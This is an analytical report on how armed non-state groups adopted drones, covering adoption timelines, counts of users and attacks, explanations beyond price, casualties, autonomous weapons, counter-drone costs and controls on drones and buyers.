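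Drone use fell as Islamic State lost its cities. In September 2017 observers reported only seven sightings. *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (Solace Global Risk, 2025) reprints Haugstvedt's yearly totals, which show that attacks by armed groups worldwide fell 87%, from 252 in 2017 to 34 in 2018, while consumer drones were getting cheaper. Islamic State had evidently depended on its territory, workshops and supply lines, and cheaper drones did not make up for losing them.

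### Similar prices, different dates

The table shows how long other groups took. Most of the dates come from Chávez and Swed, Haugstvedt, and Lyammouri and Milnes's *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (2026). The Colombian date is based on defence ministry figures reported by The Guardian.

| Group | First recorded attack | Time since the Phantom's launch |
|---|---|---|
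| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria | October 2016 (first deaths) | 3 years 9 months |
| PKK, a Kurdish group fighting Turkey | August 2017 | 4 years 7 months |
| Jalisco cartel, Mexico | by October 2020 | under 8 years |
| People's Defence Forces, Myanmar | after the 2021 coup | at least 8 years |
| JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel | September 2023 | 10 years 8 months |
| Tuareg-led separatists, Mali | July 2024 | 11 years 6 months |
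| Colombian armed groups | 2024 | about 11 years |
| Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) | December 2024 | 11 years 11 months |
| Islamic State Sahel Province (ISSP) | January 2026 | 13 years |

Some of these gaps reflect when a war began or resumed. Myanmar's People's Defence Forces formed only after the army's coup in 2021. Mali's separatists had a peace agreement with the government from 2015 until fighting resumed in 2023, and they attacked with drones within a year.

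Prices also differed between countries. allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026) gives a retail price for a Mavic in South African rand equivalent to just under $4,910, more than twice the American launch price of any DJI model in the earlier comparison. But price can't explain why several African groups owned drones for years before using them in attacks.

*The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups* (Morais Figueiredo, 2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, covers incidents in Africa from January 2018 to June 2023. Groups were using drones for surveillance and propaganda, but none had an established strike programme. Al-Shabaab in Somalia had flown them since at least 2018, and Islamic State's affiliate in Mozambique since at least 2020. ISWAP, counting the Boko Haram faction it grew out of, had used them since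 2014, about ten years before its first recorded drone attack.

The study mentions one possible drone attack, on a base of the Russian mercenary company Wagner in the Central African Republic in January 2023. UN experts thought it was probably a one-off. JNIM's first drone attack came only three months after the study's data end.

Colombian groups also started late and then moved quickly. The defence ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. The Guardian reports that the number of municipalities affected rose from 12 to 41 in 2025, and that almost all major armed groups were thought to be using armed drones by then. The modest fall in consumer drone prices by that time can hardly have mattered to groups with income from drug trafficking.

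The Jalisco cartel started earlier and now has a dedicated drone unit. Solace Global Risk cites Mexican media reports from 2024 that authorities were dismantling up to eight explosive-carrying drones a day in Michoacán. *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) describes a raid by some 2,500 police and soldiers during which a bomb fell on the security forces.

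### FPV drones after Ukraine

First-person-view (FPV) racing drones were already cheap before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but armed groups rarely used them as weapons. Ukraine and Russia began using them in large numbers in 2023. Lyammouri and Milnes date ISWAP's first attack with FPV-type drones to December 2024, JNIM's use of them to February 2025, and the first FPV strike with an anti-tank warhead by Mali's separatists to June 2025. The gaps from 2023 are one to two and a half years, compared with about a decade for consumer quadcopters.

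The price of a basic drone had changed little, so Ukraine's example and the spread of its expertise are better explanations than cost. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes a spokesman for the separatists, now called the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA). He said that Ukrainians trained its members in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, and that its drone unit first attacked about ten months later. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the region, and Reuters could not establish who provided the training.

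UN experts reported in 2025 that Islamic State had also sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its affiliates in the region. ISSP's first confirmed use of drones was in a coordinated assault on the main military airfield in Niamey, Niger, which was more ambitious than the early attacks of other groups. Sources disagree about whether its drones dropped weapons or only helped to guide the assault. A comment by ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, suggests that experienced operators from ISWAP may have taken part.

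Lyammouri and Milnes find that one armed group can now adopt a drone capability as little as two months after another group does. That is the shortest gap they found and may not be typical. In March 2026 the FLA said it had launched a coordinated attack with about 25 drones at Gao, in northern Mali. Outside the region, only Hezbollah, Hamas and Myanmar's opposition forces had carried out coordinated launches on that scale.

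By mid-November 2026, JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to the ACLED data in the Reuters investigation. Attacks by the FLA and its predecessors bring the total to 235 across four countries. ISWAP had carried out only 15, although it had owned drones for much longer. Elsewhere, DroneSec's *Drone Incident Summary* (2026) lists an FPV strike on an army vehicle in Myanmar in January, and Reuters mentions reports that Ethiopian rebels used drones in an attack on Addis Ababa in October.

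### How many groups use drones?

Estimates of how many armed groups have used drones range from 40 to 469, mainly because researchers count different things over different periods. Chávez and Swed include groups that used drones only for surveillance. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* and ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) count only groups that have attacked with them.

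| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chávez and Swed | Groups with any drone incident, up to 2020 | 40 |
| Vision of Humanity | Groups with at least one drone attack | 6 in 2018, 91 in 2023 |
| ACLED | Groups with at least one drone attack in five years | 469 by 2025 |
| Haugstvedt | Attacks from 2006 to 2023 | 1,122 |
| Lyammouri and Milnes | Incidents in seven African countries, September 2023 to July 2026 | 245 |

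The figure of 469 can make the spread look wider than it is, because ACLED lists many small local militias individually, and Myanmar alone has a great many of them. Armed groups used drones in at least 17 countries in 2025.

First-time use may have slowed, although ACLED describes the growth in users as exponential. Of the 469 groups, 58 attacked with drones for the first time in 2025. Very few groups were attacking with drones in 2018, so most of the other 411 must have started between 2019 and 2024, at an average of almost 70 a year.

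Counts of attacks are probably too low. According to its coding guide, ACLED can count several strikes as one event, and it records a drone strike during a gun battle as an armed clash. Haugstvedt includes only incidents with details such as a verifiable date, place and target, which leaves 22 for Mexico up to 2023, far fewer than the government reports. The total of 252 attacks worldwide in 2017 also looks low, because Islamic State would have carried out 180 to 300 in just three months at the peak rate Rassler gives.

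Counts of drone attacks in the same conflict also differ between sources. Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 drone attacks in 2025, while ACLED counted 149. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports nearly 60 attacks by insurgents across Africa in 2025, almost triple the 2024 total. But ACLED had recorded more than 100 cases of drone violence by JNIM alone by early 2026, with a surge in 2025.

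Surveillance flights are the hardest to count, because often nobody notices them or knows who sent the drone. Morais Figueiredo could not identify the user in 26% of incidents. Some of the best information on how groups buy drones comes from UN expert panels, which interview former fighters and people the groups abducted. But those interviews cover few groups, and the panels don't produce a worldwide count. A group's first recorded attack may also come well after its first attempt, so some of the lags in the earlier table are probably too long.

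### Does price explain who adopted?

In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed test several explanations for drone adoption on 998 armed groups active between 1995 and 2019. They find that ties to other groups are the strongest predictor of whether a group has a drone programme. Groups are also more likely to adopt drones if they are sponsored by Iran, attack more intensively or traffic drugs. They reject the view that drone use is mostly confined to Iranian-backed jihadists who hold territory in the Middle East.

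Even if all 40 drone users in the 2020 study are among the 998 groups, about 96% of the groups had no recorded drone use. Some had disbanded before cheap drones existed, but many others could have bought a DJI Phantom and apparently didn't.

The later growth is also too fast for price to explain by itself. Between 2018 and 2023 the number of groups attacking with drones rose fifteenfold, while DJI's entry-level price fell by 25% over roughly the same period, from $399 in 2019 to $299 in 2024. If price were the only cause, the elasticity of demand would be

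ln(91 / 6) / ln(399 / 299) ≈ 9.4

That is about six times the best estimate for industrial robots.

Price did matter earlier. In *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, Chávez and Swed find that the early users were groups with greater resources and skills, and that better commercial drones made it possible for many others to use them from about 2013. If only military drones existed, JNIM and the Mexican cartels might have none. Once a usable drone cost less than $1,000, however, further price cuts made little difference to who could afford one.

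Contacts don't fully explain the timing either. Boko Haram pledged allegiance to Islamic State in 2015, but ISWAP's first recorded drone attack came almost eight years after Islamic State's campaign in Mosul. ADF Magazine reports that al-Shabaab and Islamic State's Somali branch are working with the Houthis to develop drones, yet the two Somali groups still use them mostly for purposes other than attack. Well-connected groups may also be larger and richer, so part of the apparent effect of contacts could come from size.

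ICCT's *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East* finds that the five groups it examines (Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis, Islamic State and the PKK) all kept up drone programmes for years but differed in timing, methods and strategy. Holding territory seems to have helped Islamic State build drones in large numbers. Morais Figueiredo finds that many drone incidents in West Africa occurred in border regions where governments have little control.

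According to Rassler, two Bangladeshi brothers used companies in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh to buy equipment for Islamic State. Skilled people also matter, whether they join a group, visit as trainers or learn through practice. In the Sahel, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that operators with only basic skills made up about 71% of the documented mix in 2024 and 43% in 2025.

Cheaper drones could still increase the number of attacks by groups that already know how to use them. Lyammouri and Milnes conclude from their modelling that a shortage of drones probably limits the Sahel groups more than a lack of ability does. JNIM mostly uses drones it can recover and reuse, which fits that explanation. The difficulty of smuggling drones into the desert may limit the groups' supply as much as price does.

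### What the attacks achieved

Most recorded attacks up to 2023 killed few people. Haugstvedt found 494 deaths and 868 injuries in the roughly 620 attacks with casualty figures, an average of 0.79 deaths per attack. Two attacks, which also involved missiles, caused at least 200 of those deaths, and without them the average is 0.47. About half of all attacks reached their targets, and defenders stopped 37%. The Houthis launched the two attacks with the most drones, 17 and 14, and both reportedly failed completely.

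Armed groups aimed about half of their drone attacks at military targets. The Houthis attacked civilian infrastructure unusually often, carrying out 88% of the recorded drone attacks on civilian airports and all of those on commercial ships.

Islamic State was defeated despite its drones. Rassler finds that their impact was short-lived and that they caused relatively few deaths, although a surgeon in Mosul estimated that they caused at least ten injuries a day at the peak. Soldiers fighting the group had to watch for drones even though their own side controlled the airspace, and Chávez and Swed report that allied troops sometimes had to move or retreat. In JNIM's first drone attack, the drone dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded.

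A single successful drone attack can still cause enormous damage. According to Chávez and Swed, a drone flown by Russian-backed separatists destroyed a Ukrainian arms depot holding munitions worth an estimated $1 billion.

Drones have changed how insurgents fight in the Sahel. Corey-Boulet and colleagues report that drones have ended the control of the air that jets and helicopters once gave governments. In about 69% of the incidents that Lyammouri and Milnes analysed, drones struck fixed sites such as bases and militia camps. In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM seized parts of Kidal in a joint assault that included FPV strikes. Ground forces also took part, so it is hard to tell how much the drones contributed.

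Drones have killed far more people in Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been fighting the army since April 2023. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports ACLED's count of at least 2,670 deaths from drones in 2025, more than five times the number Haugstvedt found worldwide in 18 years. Deaths rose 600% in a year while attacks rose 81%, so deaths per attack almost quadrupled. Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026) adds that drones caused nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths that UN monitors documented in Sudan in the first ten months of 2026.

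Those figures include attacks by both sides, so they don't show how many people the RSF killed. ACLED traces the army's drone technology to Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and the RSF's to networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group. Drone use in the war with the highest drone death toll in these sources therefore depends heavily on foreign supply, and the price of a consumer quadcopter explains little of it.

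## What besides price limits armed groups' use of autonomous machines?

Now that a usable drone costs a few hundred dollars, most armed groups are limited less by price than by a shortage of trained people, reliance on outside suppliers and their enemies' defences. Weapons that choose their own targets would need no pilots, which could make price the main limit again, but the public evidence that any armed group uses them is weak. Ground robots and humanoids are even less useful to armed groups, because a pickup truck or a small drone is cheaper and usually works better.

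### Money, organisation and industry

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. He first applied this "adoption-capacity theory" to states, then to suicide bombing in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010). Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to recruit and train people differently. Established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it. Al-Qaeda was young and had no settled methods, and it sent members to learn from Hezbollah before bombing two American embassies in 1998.

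For drones, the theory predicts that contacts and organisation matter more than further price cuts. This fits the finding that ties to other groups are the best predictor of which groups have drone programmes. Horowitz also finds that older groups struggle with innovations that overturn their methods but are often better at adopting small improvements. Hezbollah and the PKK were decades old when they started using armed drones, so the theory fits them only if drones count as a small improvement. The theory is hard to test because nobody can say in advance which kind of innovation a drone is.

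Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the suicide-bombing data in *The spread of military innovations* and found that the data don't support Horowitz. They found that groups fighting very powerful states were more likely to use suicide attacks, which suggests that need matters more than capacity. But need alone can't explain drone use, since many groups faced stronger armies for a decade before they attacked with a drone.

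In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), the Gillis argue that advanced drones require industrial skill, infrastructure and organisation that few countries have. They compare counting a country's drones without considering this support to counting its trains without asking how much railway it has. Their article in The Diplomat, *Why concerns over drone proliferation are overblown* (2016), adds that armed groups have far more cost-effective weapons, such as mortars and car bombs.

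That prediction failed within months, when Islamic State began its drone bombing campaign. The Gillis were thinking of large aircraft like the American Reaper, but armed groups used smaller ones. They also doubted that Turkey could match the older Predator, but Turkey's TB2 is now a standard example of that class. They were right that owning a drone is different from using it well, since only about half of the attacks recorded up to 2023 reached their targets. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) develops this point. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones still need support from other forces.

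### Open technology and the balance of power

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism, expects the opposite of what the Gillis predicted. In *Power to the People* (2020), she distinguishes closed technologies, which states control, from open ones, which anyone can buy and adapt. Violent groups rarely use the most advanced weapons, preferring ones that are accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and useful in many settings. The main historical examples are dynamite and the AK-47 rifle.

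*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a book review, reports that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings occurred within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that supply matters, but the evidence would be stronger if it were compared with the share of people who lived within that distance. Explosives factories served mines, railways and building sites, so much of the industrial population may have lived within 150 miles of one.

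Consumer drones have nearly all the traits on Cronin's list, so the theory explains why groups chose them over anything like a Reaper. It explains the timing less well, because the drones already had these traits in 2013. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), Deborah Avant points out that almost all of these traits also make a technology useful to everyone else, so the list can't separate dangerous products from harmless ones. In reply to a question about the choice of cases, Cronin notes that the book also covers why rival explosives such as gelignite never caught on as dynamite did.

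In *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (2016), T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine officer, argues that many small, smart and cheap weapons can overwhelm a few expensive ones, as aircraft did battleships, and that this shifts power towards weaker states, groups and even individuals. Drones have indeed ended governments' control of the air in the Sahel. But scale still favours states, as Hammes's own figures show. He imagines a factory with a hundred 3D printers that makes 10,000 drones a day, and puts the cost of one printed autonomous drone at $2,500. At that price, the factory's output would cost $25 million a day, or about $9 billion a year.

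Strong states can also copy cheap weapons. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn (2026) report that the United States reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed-136 and took its own version through procurement in 18 months. They expect both states and armed groups to use large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons, which they call "precise mass". If both sides have these weapons, the weaker side doesn't necessarily gain.

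### The arithmetic of pilots

A piloted drone needs a trained person for every flight. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that without this requirement, a small group "can launch as many weapons as they can afford". The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) makes the same argument and calls a weapon scalable if simply having more of it increases its impact.

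For a group with pilots, the number of flights in a month is the smaller of two quantities:

- budget / price per drone
- number of pilots × flights per pilot

Suppose a group has $700,000 a month to spend on single-use drones and 50 pilots who can each fly 20 missions. The last row adds $1,500 per drone, roughly what the Pentagon paid for guidance kits for Ukraine:

| | Drone costs $350 | Drone costs $175 |
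|---|---|---|
| Drones the budget can buy | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Flights with pilots | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flights without pilots, if autonomy is free | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Flights without pilots, if autonomy adds $1,500 | 378 | 418 |

When the number of pilots limits how many drones a group can fly, halving the price of a drone doesn't increase the number of flights. If autonomy removes that limit and adds nothing to the price, halving the price doubles the number of flights, so a cost curve for drones is a direct forecast of how much a group can do. But if autonomy is expensive, the group manages fewer flights than it did with pilots. In this example, autonomy increases the number of flights only if the complete drone costs less than $700.

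Russell told the committee that a group converting civilian drones in small numbers would gain no particular advantage from autonomy, because human pilots will be more effective for the foreseeable future. The Sahel groups are probably short of drones rather than pilots, so removing the pilots would not help them much. Russell worries about mass production. He also thinks nobody can stop the software from spreading, and copying it costs almost nothing, so the last row of the table may not stay accurate for long.

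Russell's most alarming scenario depends on weapons that cost about as much as a landmine, around £6 (about $8), with tens of thousands or even millions launched at once. A million drones at $350 each would cost $350 million, which few armed groups could afford. At a learning rate of 20%, getting from $350 to about $8 would take 17 doublings of cumulative production, or more than 100,000 times all the production so far. Today's FPV drones won't reach that price through production experience alone, so the weapon would have to be a much smaller and simpler machine. Russell describes one in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology: a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish.

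The arithmetic also counts only the pilot, leaving out the people who store, move, prepare and launch the drones and decide where to send them. Hammes describes a Chinese truck from which a crew of two can launch 18 large drones, or nine per person. At that ratio, launching 10,000 at once would take about 1,100 people. Sending extra drones to make up for unreliable ones helps less than it seems, because identical machines running the same software tend to fail in the same conditions. This weakens Russell's argument that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough because an attacker can send three.

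### Do armed groups use autonomous targeting?

The answer depends partly on the definition. According to Russell, the UN and the United States both mean roughly a weapon that can find, select and attack a target without further human intervention, while Britain has reserved the term for much more sophisticated machines. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what the term means. The table uses the UN's definition:

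| Case | User | How the weapon got its target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Saudi oil facilities, 2019 | Houthis by their own account, Iran according to the US | People set the coordinates in advance |
| Kargu-2 drones in Libya, 2020 | Forces of the Turkish-backed government | Disputed |
| Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones, 2026 | Hezbollah | A pilot steers by video |
| Russian drone, 2026 | Russia's military | Software, reportedly |

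None of these is a confirmed case of an armed group using a weapon that chose its own target. According to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, the drones in the Saudi attack were probably not fully autonomous, because they apparently flew to preset coordinates by satellite navigation. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) describes the Russian case, which involves a state.

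The closest example of an armed group using autonomous weapons comes from Libya. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Kargu drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, and treats this as autonomous use. The quoted words don't establish autonomy, since a person can also engage someone remotely. Turkey's ambassador told a meeting in Geneva in 2023 that the Kargu had never been autonomous. Russell had kept copies of the original advertisements, which offered autonomous attacks that used face recognition to target people. They show what the maker said the drone could do, but not how anyone used it in Libya. The users were also fighting for an internationally recognised government, although that government depended heavily on militias.

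Other sources make broader claims. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists "AI-assisted targeting" among the methods of armed groups, but the phrase could cover anything from a camera that follows a moving object to a weapon that selects its own targets. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reports what experts fear rather than what groups have done. Unreported cases are quite possible. Wreckage may show that a drone carried a capable computer without showing whether software or a pilot chose the target.

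Hezbollah's experience suggests why armed groups might not hurry to adopt autonomous drones. Autonomy is attractive militarily partly because the drone doesn't need a radio link, which can be jammed. Hezbollah got the same protection by connecting the pilot to the drone with an optical fibre. Stracquadanio (2026), in *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*, traces the method to Ukraine. An analyst close to Hezbollah told Domani (*Con un joystick è cambiata la guerra di Hezbollah*, 2026) that the group makes the drones locally and that they cost $300. The analyst has reason to make them sound cheap and home-grown, but the price is in line with Ukraine's.

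If armed groups get autonomous weapons soon, a state will probably supply the first ones. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon*, groups with state support, such as Hezbollah and Hamas, pioneered the use of drones because they had more money and expertise. War on the Rocks notes that the Houthis now also build their own versions of Iranian drones. Jennifer Spindel writes in the roundtable that Cronin thinks armed groups are unlikely to adopt full artificial intelligence but will keep using autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Those terms are broad enough to include a consumer drone that follows its owner, so the forecast doesn't show that any group has a weapon that picks its own targets.

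### Ground robots and humanoids

Low prices have done less to attract armed groups to ground robots than to drones. Fighters in Iraq and Syria improvised some remote-controlled guns and vehicles in the 2010s, but unlike quadcopters, these never became common weapons. Hammes expected in 2016 that land robots would take much longer to field than flying ones, because the ground is the most complex place to fight. A ground robot has to recognise and cross the walls, ditches and rubble that a drone flies over.

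Ground robots can carry more than small drones, but armed groups already have ordinary vehicles. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya finds that most armed groups there convert civilian all-terrain vehicles for combat. A truck with a driver needs no special software, and any mechanic can repair it. Robots become more attractive where drones make driving too dangerous. That is why Ukraine's army uses many remote-controlled ground vehicles to carry supplies and wounded soldiers, and armed groups could copy that as they copied FPV drones.

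A humanoid is a poor weapon at today's prices. Unitree's cheapest full humanoid costs about $4,300, the price of about 12 FPV drones. Walking at 4 km an hour on a charge that lasts two to four hours, a humanoid can travel at most 8 to 16 km on flat ground, and a small one can carry only a few kilograms. An FPV drone covers 10 km in minutes. Robots also struggle in unfamiliar places, and an armed group can't rearrange a battlefield for a robot the way a warehouse can rearrange its shelves.

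A humanoid would mainly be useful for replacing people, but many armed groups have cheap labour. The earlier break-even formula gives a rough estimate that a robot must cost less than about $1,700 to be worth buying, if a porter and a robot supervisor each cost $1 an hour, one supervisor looks after five robots, and the robots work at half human speed. That is well under half the price of Unitree's cheapest model. The calculation leaves out danger, which could make a group willing to pay more to spare its members. Horowitz notes that suicide bombing does the reverse by using people in place of expensive weapons such as missiles.

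This could change if humanoids become able to work reliably in unfamiliar places. They would then be an open technology in Cronin's sense, widely sold for ordinary purposes and easy to adapt. Better software would do more to make this happen than another halving of the price.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Defence limits what drones achieve, but it often costs more than the attack. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that air defences often cost 5 to 100 times as much to use as a weapon like the Shahed. The table divides the price of one shot by the price of the drone, using their figures for the first two defences and the Shahed, and the prices of interceptor drones given earlier:

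| Defence | Price per shot | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed | Compared with a $300 FPV drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 times | 13,000 times |
| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | 3.6 times | 420 times |
| Merops interceptor drone | $15,000 | 0.4 times | 50 times |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | 0.07 times | 8 times |

Cheap interceptors now cost less than the Shaheds they destroy, but still cost more than FPV drones, which most armed groups are far more likely to have. Misses raise the cost of each interception further. One jammer can stop many drones at almost no cost per drone, but Hezbollah removed this defence, the cheapest available, by making its drones immune to jamming. Arab News' *How fiber-optic drones are changing the face of modern warfare* (2026) describes a dangerous gap in Israel's defences, and Diamond (2026), in *Israel’s military and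 tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat*, reports on the search for a countermeasure.

Even at a bad cost ratio, a $125,000 shot is worthwhile if it saves a radar or several lives, and rich states can outspend almost any armed group. Firing one Coyote at each of JNIM's 187 recorded drone attacks in the Sahel would have cost about $23 million. The larger expense is keeping a defence ready at every base and town, because the attacker chooses where to strike. Mali and its neighbours can afford much less of that than Israel can.

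Defenders can also run out of interceptors. The United Arab Emirates counted 689 Iranian drones by the third day of the war in 2026, while Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025. Horowitz and Kahn report that defenders in Ukraine have often shot down up to 80% of such drones. At that rate, about 138 of the 689 would get through. Few armed groups can launch attacks on that scale without a state's help.

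### Controls on drones and buyers

Remote identification makes a drone broadcast its identity and position, and often its pilot's location. American regulators began enforcing it in 2024. It helps police find careless pilots and separate ordinary flights from suspicious ones, but it doesn't physically stop an attack. It is also little use in a war zone where the government doesn't control the territory.

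Some makers have built flight restrictions into their drones. In 2017 DJI blocked its drones from flying over much of Iraq and Syria. Islamic State's drone attacks fell sharply later that year, but the group was also losing its cities and workshops, so it is hard to tell how much the block contributed. Such restrictions depend on the maker's cooperation, which can change. For example, DJI replaced most of its automatic flight bans in the United States with warnings in January 2025.

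Checks on buyers have led to some arrests. The Cipher Brief's *Terrorists’ Use of Drones and Other Emerging Technologies* reports that police in Denmark arrested people for trying to buy drones for Islamic State. But Islamic State had bought equipment from at least 16 companies, and a shop can rarely tell a dangerous customer from a hobbyist. Dass, in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, therefore recommends combining intelligence work with tighter laws and ways to trace users. This may work better against small domestic cells than against an insurgency with its own smuggling routes. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, find that domestic extremists are adding drones to their plots, inspired by their use on the battlefield.

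The history of dynamite offers some evidence that regulation can help. According to Hammes, regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, while the United States, which failed to regulate dynamite, had 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists between 1867 and 1934. He adds that American bombings continued until the country dealt with their social causes, so factors other than regulation may also explain part of the reduction in Europe.

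Export rules have worked poorly where states want armed groups to get the weapons. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2023) called the deterrent effect of sanctions negligible and found armed groups using consumer drones. Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) reports that the arms embargo was still being violated continuously, with Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey among the violators. In Sudan, companies and brokers from several countries have supplied the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces through Chad, Libya and Somalia, according to Libya Security Monitor's *UN report mentions Libya as one of the transit and logistical hubs* (2026). Controls can still delay weapons and raise their price, which matters most to groups without a sponsor.

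Russell would control factories instead of software. He argues that nobody could secretly make millions of autonomous weapons under a treaty with inspections like those for chemical weapons. Piloted drones would also need a physical separation between the computer and the weapon's firing circuit, so that a software update couldn't make them autonomous. Such a treaty has become harder to carry out since Russell first proposed a ban in 2015. Ukraine alone can now make more than 8 million piloted FPV drones a year, so inspectors would have to examine how an enormous number of legal weapons work, and countries at war would have to agree to redesign them.
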